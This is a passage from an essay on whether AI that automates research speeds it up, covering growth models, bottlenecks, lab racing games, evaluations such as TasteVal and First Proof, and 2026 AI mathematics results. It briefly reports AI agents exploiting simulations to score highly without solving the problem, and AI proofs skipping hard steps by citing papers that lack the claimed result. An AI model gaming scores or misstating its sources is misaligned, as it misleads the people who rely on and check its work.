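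*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) considers the case where λ is 1 and machines do every research task. Any φ above zero then makes incomes infinite in a finite time. The paper also discusses what might prevent this. Innovation seems to have become harder on average, which suggests a low φ, but whether AI could help depends on the reason. One possible reason is that each researcher can master only a shrinking share of human knowledge. An AI that can absorb much more might escape that limit. But if the best ideas have already been found, AI may search better than people do without changing what is left to find.

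Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites evidence that φ is below 1 for both economic growth and Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. He concludes that a surge in AI capabilities would probably raise growth rates more at first than later. With φ below 1, the loop could still either explode or fade, because when λ is 0.6 an explosion only requires φ to exceed 0.4.

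Growth can also explode in Aghion, Jones and Jones's equations when machines do only half the tasks, provided plenty of machine work can make up for scarce human work. In a margin note, Charles Jones thanks Phil Trammell for finding and correcting a mistake in the proof of this result. According to a later note, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro supplied an elegant proof.

Software research also depends on hardware, and both depend on money. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that make one another more productive. Their model has a technological loop, in which advances in one sector help research in others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation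 of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration by itself. The odds are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The piece draws on mathematics by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors, so it isn't independent support for the simulation.

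The loops also differ in how easily people can steer them. A lab can improve its software on computers it already has, but making more chips requires factories and power supplies, which take years to build and usually need a government's permission. The loop that Forethought thinks is most likely to sustain itself is therefore probably also the easiest for outsiders to interrupt.

### Slow stages

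None of this helps much if part of the research stays slow. Suppose AI can do 60% of a 100-day project a hundred times faster. Those 60 days shrink to about 14 hours, but the other 40 days remain, so the whole project goes only about 2.5 times faster. Making the AI infinitely fast would save only another 14 hours. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Narayanan's version of the tool model relies on the same arithmetic.

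Benjamin Jones adds that a lab can reallocate its budget. Machines, buildings and materials account for roughly a third of research spending. If they all became infinitely productive, research would go 1.5 times as fast, given bottlenecks of the strength he considers typical. The lab could then spend the freed third of its budget on people, which would speed up research by another factor of 1.5, or 2.25 in all. This estimate is generous, because AI can't replace particle accelerators or laboratory buildings. If AI could do only half of the non-human work, the total speedup would be a factor of 1.44.

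Much larger gains require AI to take over what people do now. With the same assumptions, Jones's formula gives these upper limits for an infinitely capable AI:

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. Jones, an economist, points out that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, but progress in understanding the economy hasn't sped up by as much.

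Jones bases his estimate of how strong the bottlenecks are mainly on a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found bottlenecks in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields it covered. But they inferred this from differences in the people doing the research, so the result may not apply to machines. Jones thinks a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. He expects much less in drug development and particle physics.

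*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts weak links of this kind into a model of the whole American economy. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had gone on doing only the tasks they did in 1950. In their model, economic growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but explodes around 2060 if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. The figures are preliminary, and they rely on ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks machines took over in which year, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

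The forecasts of six years and 2060 are far apart. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist but find that they don't prevent an explosion if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. So the disagreement is mostly about how long the last human tasks will remain, which we can't learn from a growth model. Company records are a better place to look for signs that AI research is already speeding up.

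In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) expect scientists' judgement to remain necessary for about another ten years. They divide research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They multiply the productivity of each stage to get overall scientific productivity. A large enough improvement in one stage can therefore make up for low productivity in another, so a weak stage is less of an obstacle than in Benjamin Jones's model. They also assume that AI will stay worse than people at judgement. That already looks doubtful for some kinds of research, since Claude agents designed every experiment in Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models.

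In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) also thinks people will still have to decide which hypothesis to test. He adds that weak links could delay AI's benefits and bring its dangers sooner, because most links have to improve before an economy grows much faster, while an attacker needs to break only one.

Physical experiments seem to be the hardest bottleneck to remove. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI can produce hypotheses for almost nothing, the backlog will move to the laboratory. They work at Google DeepMind, so they have no obvious reason to play down what AI can do. Their main example is medicine, where the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite better computational design. A new molecule from an AI agent may still need a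 decade of trials.

Better AI could even make those trials harder. If it designs treatments for smaller groups of patients, each trial has fewer people to recruit from. AI agents also can't make a chronic disease progress faster, or shorten a growing season to test whether a crop survives drought.

Tomašev and colleagues consider two alternatives to experiments. An agent could search existing records, but these mostly reveal correlations, and scientists usually want to know what causes what. It could also run simulations, but these are often crude, and agents are good at exploiting them to get a high score without solving the real problem. Both methods can help discard bad ideas early.

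The authors don't treat the bottleneck as permanent. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and robotic laboratories can already run some experiments without supervision. They expect progress to be fastest where a computer can check the answer. Even there, an attempt can be expensive. They consider the Navier–Stokes result fairly capital-intensive because it took a large deployment of the most advanced models.

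A bottleneck gives people more time, but it gives them control only if someone decides which research goes ahead. Waiting for wheat to grow only delays research, whereas an ethics committee can direct it by refusing a trial, and a laboratory director can direct it by choosing ten of ten thousand proposed experiments. If physical testing remains scarce, choices like the director's will become more important, at least until labs hand them to AI as well.

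### What makes a problem worth researching

In Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, companies prefer to develop inventions that will earn them more. Profits rise with both the size of the market and the price. The two effects often favour different inventions, because abundant goods have larger markets but scarce goods tend to be more expensive. When one good can easily replace the other, market size usually matters more, and companies concentrate their research on the abundant good. When the goods are poor substitutes, the high price of the scarce good leads companies to shift research back towards it.

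Suppose an AI company can develop one of two drugs at the same cost. The first would earn $100 from each of ten million patients, and the second $400 from each of one million. The company will choose the first, because $1 billion is more than $400 million. Better AI may make both drugs cheaper to find without changing that choice. But if a government promised $700 million for the second drug on top of its sales, the company would choose the second.

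This theory seems to support the economic-process model, since profit sets the research agenda whatever individual scientists care about. But it also shows which prices someone would have to change to redirect research. Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and two co-authors applied the theory to energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). They found that temporary taxes and research subsidies could permanently redirect innovation from dirty to clean energy, provided the two were close enough substitutes. Once clean technology had caught up, companies would keep improving it because doing so was profitable. In that case, a government that acts early can set a direction that competition then maintains.

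Tomašev and colleagues worry about the same incentives. They expect expensive AI research to favour applied work that pays off soon, such as drugs and batteries, over basic theory that anyone can use for free. Agents that maximise financial returns might neglect tropical diseases, as the pharmaceutical industry has. They propose public computing centres reserved for basic research. They also want to adapt advance market commitments, in which governments or charities promise to buy a vaccine at a minimum price if someone develops it.

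The larger proposal from Tomašev and colleagues is a market in which AI agents trade hypotheses, data and access to laboratories. Much of it is speculative, including tokens that represent shares in an idea. The proposal doesn't fit neatly into either model. Prices would determine which hypotheses get tested, and people might never look at most of them. But Tomašev and colleagues insist that someone has to design the market deliberately, because otherwise it will undersupply knowledge that benefits everyone. People would no longer control individual projects, but they could still control the market's rules if they agreed on them.

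Famous theorems fit the theory less neatly, because hardly anybody buys them and a lab earns prestige from them instead.

AI can also influence scientists' choices when profit plays little role. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, imagines every possible question as a point on a line. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so people can estimate an unknown answer from the known ones on either side. The estimate is least certain halfway between them, where its variance is X/4 if the known answers are a distance X apart. People act on an estimate only if its variance is at most some limit q, so they can act on every estimate in the gap only if X is at most 4q.

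Scientists in this model earn rewards in proportion to how much their discoveries improve other people's decisions. Research far from existing knowledge may help with more questions, but it takes more work and is more likely to fail. Without AI, scientists tend to stay closer to what they know than would be best for society.

Gans then gives decision-makers an AI that fills in the gaps perfectly, up to a certain range. If researchers know how a drug works at doses of 10 and 50 milligrams, the AI can predict its effect at 30 but not at 100. When the range is very short, scientists ignore the AI. With a moderate range, they may choose a less ambitious question than they would without AI, so that their discovery falls exactly where the AI can connect it to existing knowledge. Gans calls this "working to the AI". Scientists become more ambitious than before only with a more capable AI.

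Gans considers the cautious choice in the middle case efficient because people can make full use of the result. This choice also looks very much like Winner's reverse adaptation. Each scientist in the model decides freely, but a company that extends the AI's range changes all their decisions at once. The company can therefore influence research in ways that neither it nor the scientists intended.

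Gans wrote in 2025 that AI tools don't generate fundamentally new knowledge outside existing domains, so the AI in his model only fills gaps. After Navier–Stokes, this assumption is hard to maintain for mathematics. It may still hold in fields where data are thin, but the model can't predict what scientists will do once AI can also go beyond what they know.

### Rivals who would both rather wait

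In the economic-process model, competition keeps research moving, but it can also discourage research. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe how closely matched companies innovate to get ahead, while those far behind may give up. If AI makes products easier to copy, some threat of imitation can push the leaders to innovate faster. But if everyone can copy a new product immediately, nobody earns back the cost of inventing it. In an extreme version of their model, each innovation still needs a human step, but the next innovation takes away its value so soon that paying for that step stops being worthwhile, and innovation tapers off.

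So the model applies only if labs are closely matched and a lead lasts long enough to be worth having. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, assumes both. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a safety level of 0.2 means an 80% chance.

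The outcome depends on how much the teams dislike losing to one another, called enmity in the model. In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If enmity is at its maximum of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The second team will then cut its safety almost to zero if that lets it win, so the leader will lose if its own safety level is above 0.2. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5, because the second team would do as well by letting the leader win as by overtaking it with a safety level of 0.3. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

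Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams can also increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can giving teams more information about their own and one another's capabilities. For example, a team that learns its rival is just behind has a reason to cut corners.

A simpler game shows why two labs might race even though both would prefer to wait. Each lab either waits until it has checked its next system properly or rushes ahead. The numbers are invented, with lab A's payoff first:

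| | Lab B waits | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Lab A rushes | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If lab B waits, lab A gets 8 by rushing and 6 by waiting. If lab B rushes, lab A gets 3 by rushing and 1 by waiting. Rushing is therefore better for lab A whatever lab B does, and the same holds for lab B. So both labs rush and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both waited. This can happen even if neither director is greedy or stupid, and more cautious directors would help only if they valued the outcomes differently.

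Suppose a government takes 3 points from any lab that rushes. Rushing alone then brings 5, less than the 6 each lab gets if both wait, and rushing together brings 0, less than the 1 a lab gets by waiting while the other rushes. Both labs now wait, even if neither trusts the other. Any penalty above 2 has this effect, provided it applies to both labs. If only lab A faces the penalty, lab A waits, lab B rushes, and they get 1 and 8. A government with only one of the labs in its territory would therefore have good reason to hesitate before imposing a penalty.

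A different change in the payoffs gives the labs more influence over the outcome. Suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but a lab that rushes alone gets only 5, perhaps because customers distrust a hurried system when a carefully tested one is coming. Lab A now prefers to wait if lab B waits, but still prefers to rush if lab B rushes. It is therefore stable for both labs to wait or for both to rush, and which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, a lab should wait only if it thinks the probability that its rival will wait is more than two-thirds.

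The outcome therefore depends on trust and verification. Inspectors who could confirm that both labs had paused might be enough, without any fine. This is compatible with what Armstrong and his co-authors found about information, because the labs would be learning something different. A lab can stop more safely if it knows that its rival has stopped, but it is more tempted to resume if it knows that its rival has nearly caught up. Ideally, inspections would reveal whether a rival has paused but not how close it is, which may be difficult when the evidence for both is on the same computers.

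Labs also face this choice more than once. In the original game, each could promise to wait as long as the other does and to rush in every later round if the other rushes. A lab that broke this promise would gain 2 immediately and lose 3 in each round afterwards, so it would gain nothing overall as long as each round matters at least 40% as much as the one before. Real labs might find it hard to make such a promise, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The promise would also fail if the first lab to automate its research completely could take a permanent lead, since the other would have no later round to punish it in.

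### Choices that appear as constants

In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model of fully automated research, the stock of machines grows because society invests a fixed share of its income. Because the share is fixed, nobody in the model can see where growth is heading and decide to invest less. Outside the model, boards, investors and legislatures make such decisions every year. If investment stopped in the model, the stock of machines would stop growing, and the growth rate of ideas would then fall toward zero for any φ below 1.

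Benjamin Jones assumes that a research team always wants the fastest progress its budget can buy, so his model excludes any lab that would rather go slowly. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that public policy and company strategy could shift AI from replacing people to assisting them, but they mostly set this possibility aside to study where current trends lead.

These are all sensible simplifications for studying growth. But a model that leaves out decision-makers can't show that there are none in the world, just as a traffic model with a fixed speed limit can't show that nobody can change the limit. Nor does including decision-makers in a model show that they control the outcome. In the two-lab game, both decision-makers understand their situation perfectly, and each still ends up with 3. Whether real labs are in that position depends on what they would lose by waiting, and we can't learn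 that from an invented table.

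## Controlled tests of what people add when AI does research

The tool model often rests on the claim that people supply the judgement in research, even when machines do most of the labour. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, for example, King (2026), whose robot Adam ran its own yeast experiments in the 2000s, thinks human scientists are still better at identifying "questions that are important rather than merely tractable".

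But research needs judgement to choose a goal, decide which experiment or argument to try next, and check whether the result is right. These judgements need separate tests, because an AI system could choose experiments better than people do and still depend on people for its goals.

### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the choice of experiments most directly in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. They keep these tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar, unused one. In the published task, participants get about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must select the best 500 million for training a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts text it hasn't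 seen.

The person or AI model under test describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports back. The agent isn't told whether the instructions came from a person. Good programmers have no advantage because participants never write code and all use the same agent. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a single chip or after five days, whichever comes first.

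Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

Efficiency here means how little computing a person or model needs to reach a given score. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach their best score and a model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. Jaffe and Sherburn average these ratios over six runs of each task and then over the tasks. They first compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the result, because a direct comparison with the expert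 ignores how far a model gets beyond the expert's best score.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), roughly equivalent to matching an expert's 40 hours of work in 17. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration, so they are mostly getting faster at finding good answers.

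This counts against any version of the tool model in which people stay in charge because they know what to try next. It doesn't bear on the choice of goals, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, wrote the scoring rules and told every participant what counted as an improvement. They also chose tasks with quick, clear scores, which are much rarer at a frontier lab.

When the scoring rule was hidden in four of the tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so we can't tell whether people would have coped better. In almost every run, both models built their own tests to replace the missing score. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test contained.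 Opus 4.5 mostly used part of its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a measure to optimize is one of the jobs that people might be expected to keep, but the newer model seems better at it than the older one.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't contain one either, so the results don't show that people supplied the originality. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe, and 8% changed the structure of a known method. Forty hours of computing on one chip may be too little to invent much.

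The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also apply their trend to two existing models of the feedback loop, though they call the results naive extrapolations. In one, the chance that better choices of experiments would by themselves keep accelerating AI progress rises from 51% to 88%. This assumes that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments, but TasteVal doesn't measure the choice of problems. In the other, the loop sustains itself under most plausible assumptions, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers,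 the loop sustains itself only under much more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A lab that kept people for their judgement might therefore make slower progress.

### Proving what mathematicians have chosen

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper posing ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each one in about five pages but had not released the answers, which they kept encrypted for about a week. Most of the questions came from lemmas, the smaller results that a larger proof depends on. They divide mathematical research into choosing questions, developing theories and finding proofs, and say they tested only the last.

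Anyone could enter First Proof, and nobody monitored the attempts. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI did alone. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision". OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to clarify steps after experts had commented, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems.

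Google DeepMind ran a stricter test, described in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) pasted the questions in unchanged and didn't interact with their agent while it worked. But they ran two versions of the agent and chose one answer to each question, and they admit that choosing drew on their own expertise. By their assessment, one version solved four of the ten problems and the other solved five, while the chosen answers solved six. Choosing between finished proofs therefore added one or two solved problems compared with using either version alone.

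The organisers ran the later rounds themselves, giving each system new problems, 24 hours and no human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June round, and First Proof (2026), the foundation that now runs the project, announced the October results. In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the highest scores are for ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

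| Round in 2026 | System | What people did during the attempt | Solved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI's internal model | Suggested strategies, asked for clarifications, picked the best attempts | At least 5, by OpenAI's estimate |
| February | Google DeepMind's Aletheia | Chose between two finished answers | 6, though experts disagreed about one |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Nothing | 5 |
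| June | ProofCouncil | Nothing | 7 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | Nothing | 7 |
| October | ProofCouncil | Nothing | 9 |

The rounds used different problems, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But the systems in October didn't need a mathematician to suggest the next step.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much human suggestions still help. It describes how Pharos, a system built around GPT-6 Astra, found a new algebraic proof that also reproves the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in geometry. Pharos took just under 20 hours with no human intervention, and found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes when experts gave it hints at the start. Three mathematicians had failed to get a solution from GPT-6 Astra Pro in an ordinary chat window, even after many rounds of guidance. The software around the model seems to have mattered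 more than the advice, though this is a single problem and other runs might have taken more or less time.

The mathematicians contributed a lot to First Proof by choosing the problems. Every statement had a known answer with a proof of limited length. A researcher with an open problem doesn't know whether the answer is within reach, or even whether the statement is true. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra got one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures and resolved two, while four other models resolved none. Open conjectures are presumably harder on average, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the choice of problem. A lab with enough compute can also make up for poor choices by trying everything. OpenAI did this in October, when it released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser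 and Grietzer, 2026).

### Checking the answer

First Proof needed people most after the AI systems had finished. In October, GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total, and thirty mathematicians then met for two days to grade the five systems' submissions. In June, the referees had often found that the AI handled routine steps meticulously but passed over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A reader can't safely skim such a proof, because the gap is likely to be in the hardest steps.

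People also had to decide what counts as correct. Feng and colleagues consulted seven experts about one of Aletheia's proofs, and five accepted it. None of the seven thought it contained an error, but they disagreed about how much detail a publishable proof needs. A formal proof would settle much of this disagreement, but not whether earlier work was properly credited. Several of the June solutions to a geometry problem copied terms and even labels from a paper by Richard Schwartz without citing it.

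The organisers could also influence the systems' answers through the scoring, though they had no part in writing the proofs. In October they introduced negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they weren't sure. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic, submitted nothing for five of the ten problems and got three right.

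### Choosing an idea to pursue

Nobody has found a good way to test the choice of goals in mathematics. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Researchers have made more progress in computer science, where they can compare research proposals and sometimes carry them out.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran a randomised trial of research ideas about language models. They gave each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or an AI agent, without saying which. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and weren't allowed to change the core of the idea. Another 58 experts then reviewed the resulting papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

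Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers preferred the AI's, giving them an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10, against 4.6 for the human ones. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 3.4 and the human ones 4.0. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, but the final difference wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once.

The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this comparison is out of date. The trial's findings about the reviewers may hold for longer. Their scores for the proposals correlated only weakly with their scores for the finished work, and among the AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to lead to work rated less exciting. If experts can't tell from a proposal what will work, they add little judgement when they choose between proposals.

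Experts also disagree with one another. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Although the designers looked for pairs on which people agree, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the answers only 77% of the time. So even if a lab lets people choose its projects, the choice may depend a great deal on which people it asks.

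A much larger comparison suggests that AI still lags behind people in choosing ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six current models with the ideas that researchers in four fields went on to pursue. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching those ideas. Experts who reviewed proposals and papers without knowing their origin gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that the models had not simply found good ideas that people overlooked.

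This gives King's claim some support, with two reservations. The reviewers were again judging AI ideas that nobody had carried out, a task that reviewers did badly in Si and colleagues' trial. Grants and fashion, as well as judgement, also influence what a field pursues, so a model could score poorly partly because it lacks information about what is easy to fund.

*IdeaTaste* also bears on Narayanan's worry that everyone who consults similar models will end up with similar ideas. The models don't seem to be stuck on a few topics. As a group, they could cite as diverse a literature as human researchers do, and they took up many of the same tasks and methods. But the study examined only what AI proposes by itself, and people might still converge if they all accept its most obvious suggestion. If ten people replace ten mediocre ideas with the same good one, the average quality goes up but the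 number of different ideas falls from ten to one. Testing for this would require giving AI suggestions to some researchers and not others, then comparing how similar the ideas are within each group.

Trials of AI assistance need a similar design. Si and colleagues randomised where an idea came from, so their experiment couldn't measure how much a scientist gains from working with an AI system. Autor and Manyika cite an experiment with radiologists that is closer to such a trial, and it found that AI assistance didn't improve diagnoses on average. But reading a scan is a much more fixed task than research.

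### Adding rivals to the experiment

In all these tests, people or AI systems work on goals that somebody else has set, and a poor performance has no effect on a field. Two models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn counted this as missing data, which is reasonable in a test of ability. In a study of steering, the refusal would be one of the most interesting results, because we would want to know whether somebody else then did the work.

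More participants wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose 200 scientists compete for 50 grants, and a trial gives half of them an AI agent. If the scientists with agents win 40 of the grants and the others win 10, the agents look very useful. But if all 200 get agents, there are still only 50 grants. The trial would have measured the advantage of having an agent when others don't. It also couldn't show whether the scientists would stop checking their agents' work once everyone had one, since that depends on what their competitors do.

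An experiment on competition would therefore have to randomise whole groups. For example, an experimenter could put four small research teams in each group and give them all the same open problem. Each team would have an agent that works quickly but sometimes produces convincing but wrong results. After every step, the team could spend time checking the agent's work or let it carry on. Beforehand, the experimenter would privately ask the teams how much checking they thought the work deserved.

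In half of the groups, each team would earn money according to the quality of its own result. In the other half, the teams would race, and the first with a plausible result would take the whole prize. If the tool model is right, teams that want more checking should do more of it in both kinds of group. If the economic-process model is right, teams in the races should check much less, and their stated preferences should hardly matter. In some races, the experimenter could also require every team to check every step. If teams were happy with this rule but had skipped the checks without it, that would suggest they already wanted to check but needed a rule that applied to everyone.

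The same set-up could measure how replaceable a team is. The experimenter would remove a randomly chosen team from some of the races before the start and see how much later a result of the same quality appears than in the other races. In a week-long race, a delay of an hour would mean that the missing team hardly mattered, while a delay of several days would mean that one team's decision to stay out has a real effect.

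Such an experiment would be expensive, but not unreasonably so. Forty groups of four teams, with one expert per team, would make 160 attempts and cost about $1.5 million at the average price of an expert attempt in TasteVal. Those attempts would provide only 40 independent observations, because the teams in a group react to one another.

The experimenter could also run several rounds and give the winners more compute each time, to imitate how successful labs attract investment. The people who run those labs would be much harder to imitate, because volunteers for a week-long contest haven't spent years building a company around winning and have no investors who might leave if they slow down.

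## Case records from mathematics in 2026: who chose the problems and who released the proofs

Most of the companies behind the main mathematical results of 2026 had investors to satisfy and rivals working on similar problems. Their records are much weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and often we have only the company's own account. Still, we can ask of each result who chose the problem, what a person typed, what the system did alone, and who decided when to publish it.

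### Unit distance and the Jacobian conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be the same distance apart. In a suitable square grid the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has many more. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found an infinite family of arrangements that exceed the grid's count by a fixed power of n.

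OpenAI came across the counterexample while evaluating the model, as it later explained in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, the blogger vzocca points out that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online database of Erdős problems, had put the unit distance problem on a top-ten list on 16 April. Bloom did this partly to correct the impression that all Erdős problems were trivial puzzles nobody had tried. We can't tell whether anyone at OpenAI used the list, but a company that wants a hard test can easily find out which problems mathematicians consider hard.

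The counterexample uses ideas from algebraic number theory, a different part of mathematics. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), most mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture, and an expert with the right background who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. Nobody with that background had a particular reason to look. This is some evidence against a simple belief in replaceability, because the problem was famous and the discovery seems to have been within reach, yet nobody made it. Mathematicians did use the idea once they had it, and by August OpenAI could list five papers that built on it, including one that disproves a well-known conjecture about sums and products of real numbers.

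The next famous result came from GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a model that customers could already use. According to the newsletter writer Alberto (2026), it proved the fifty-year-old cycle double cover conjecture on 10 July. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected when any one link is cut has a collection of loops that together pass along every link exactly twice. Its prompt included an instruction to work for at least eight hours before "even thinking of returning or giving up", but the model returned a proof after one hour.

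Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, tweeted a counterexample that Claude Fable had found to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. Anyone can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

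Finding the example was the hard part. Alberto reports that Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found it by brute force, and that Tao worked out the idea behind it in a long exchange with GPT-5.6, a competitor's model. Alberto describes Fable as working alone, but someone had to ask it about the Jacobian conjecture. That seems to have been Alpöge, who also announced the result.

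### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. One improved the upper limits on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions. Another proved the existence of non-sofic groups, which are infinite systems of symmetries that finite ones can't approximate in a certain sense. A third determined the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point of a regular grid inside it. The rest included results on three problems from Bloom's database.

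OpenAI put the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, using the prices of its Sol model. The programmer Willison (2026) read this as $2,000 per result, but OpenAI's wording supports about $200 for each of the ten results. The figure leaves out failed attempts, and Willison noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many there were. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. If the rate were 2% and a failure cost as much as a success, the ten results would have taken 500 attempts and cost about $100,000.

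OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a formal proof of each result. The company takes responsibility for their correctness but attributes the arguments to the system, because it thinks claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the proofs came about. It did not include the prompts in its announcement or explain there why it chose these ten.

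### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether, under the equations engineers use for real fluids, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranks OpenAI's solution as the most important AI proof up to then "by a significant margin". It is also the case where we know the most about what people did.

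OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August, so they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two of which ask for a proof that the flow stays smooth and two for a proof that it can break down. The researchers gave the opposing versions to separate groups of agents.

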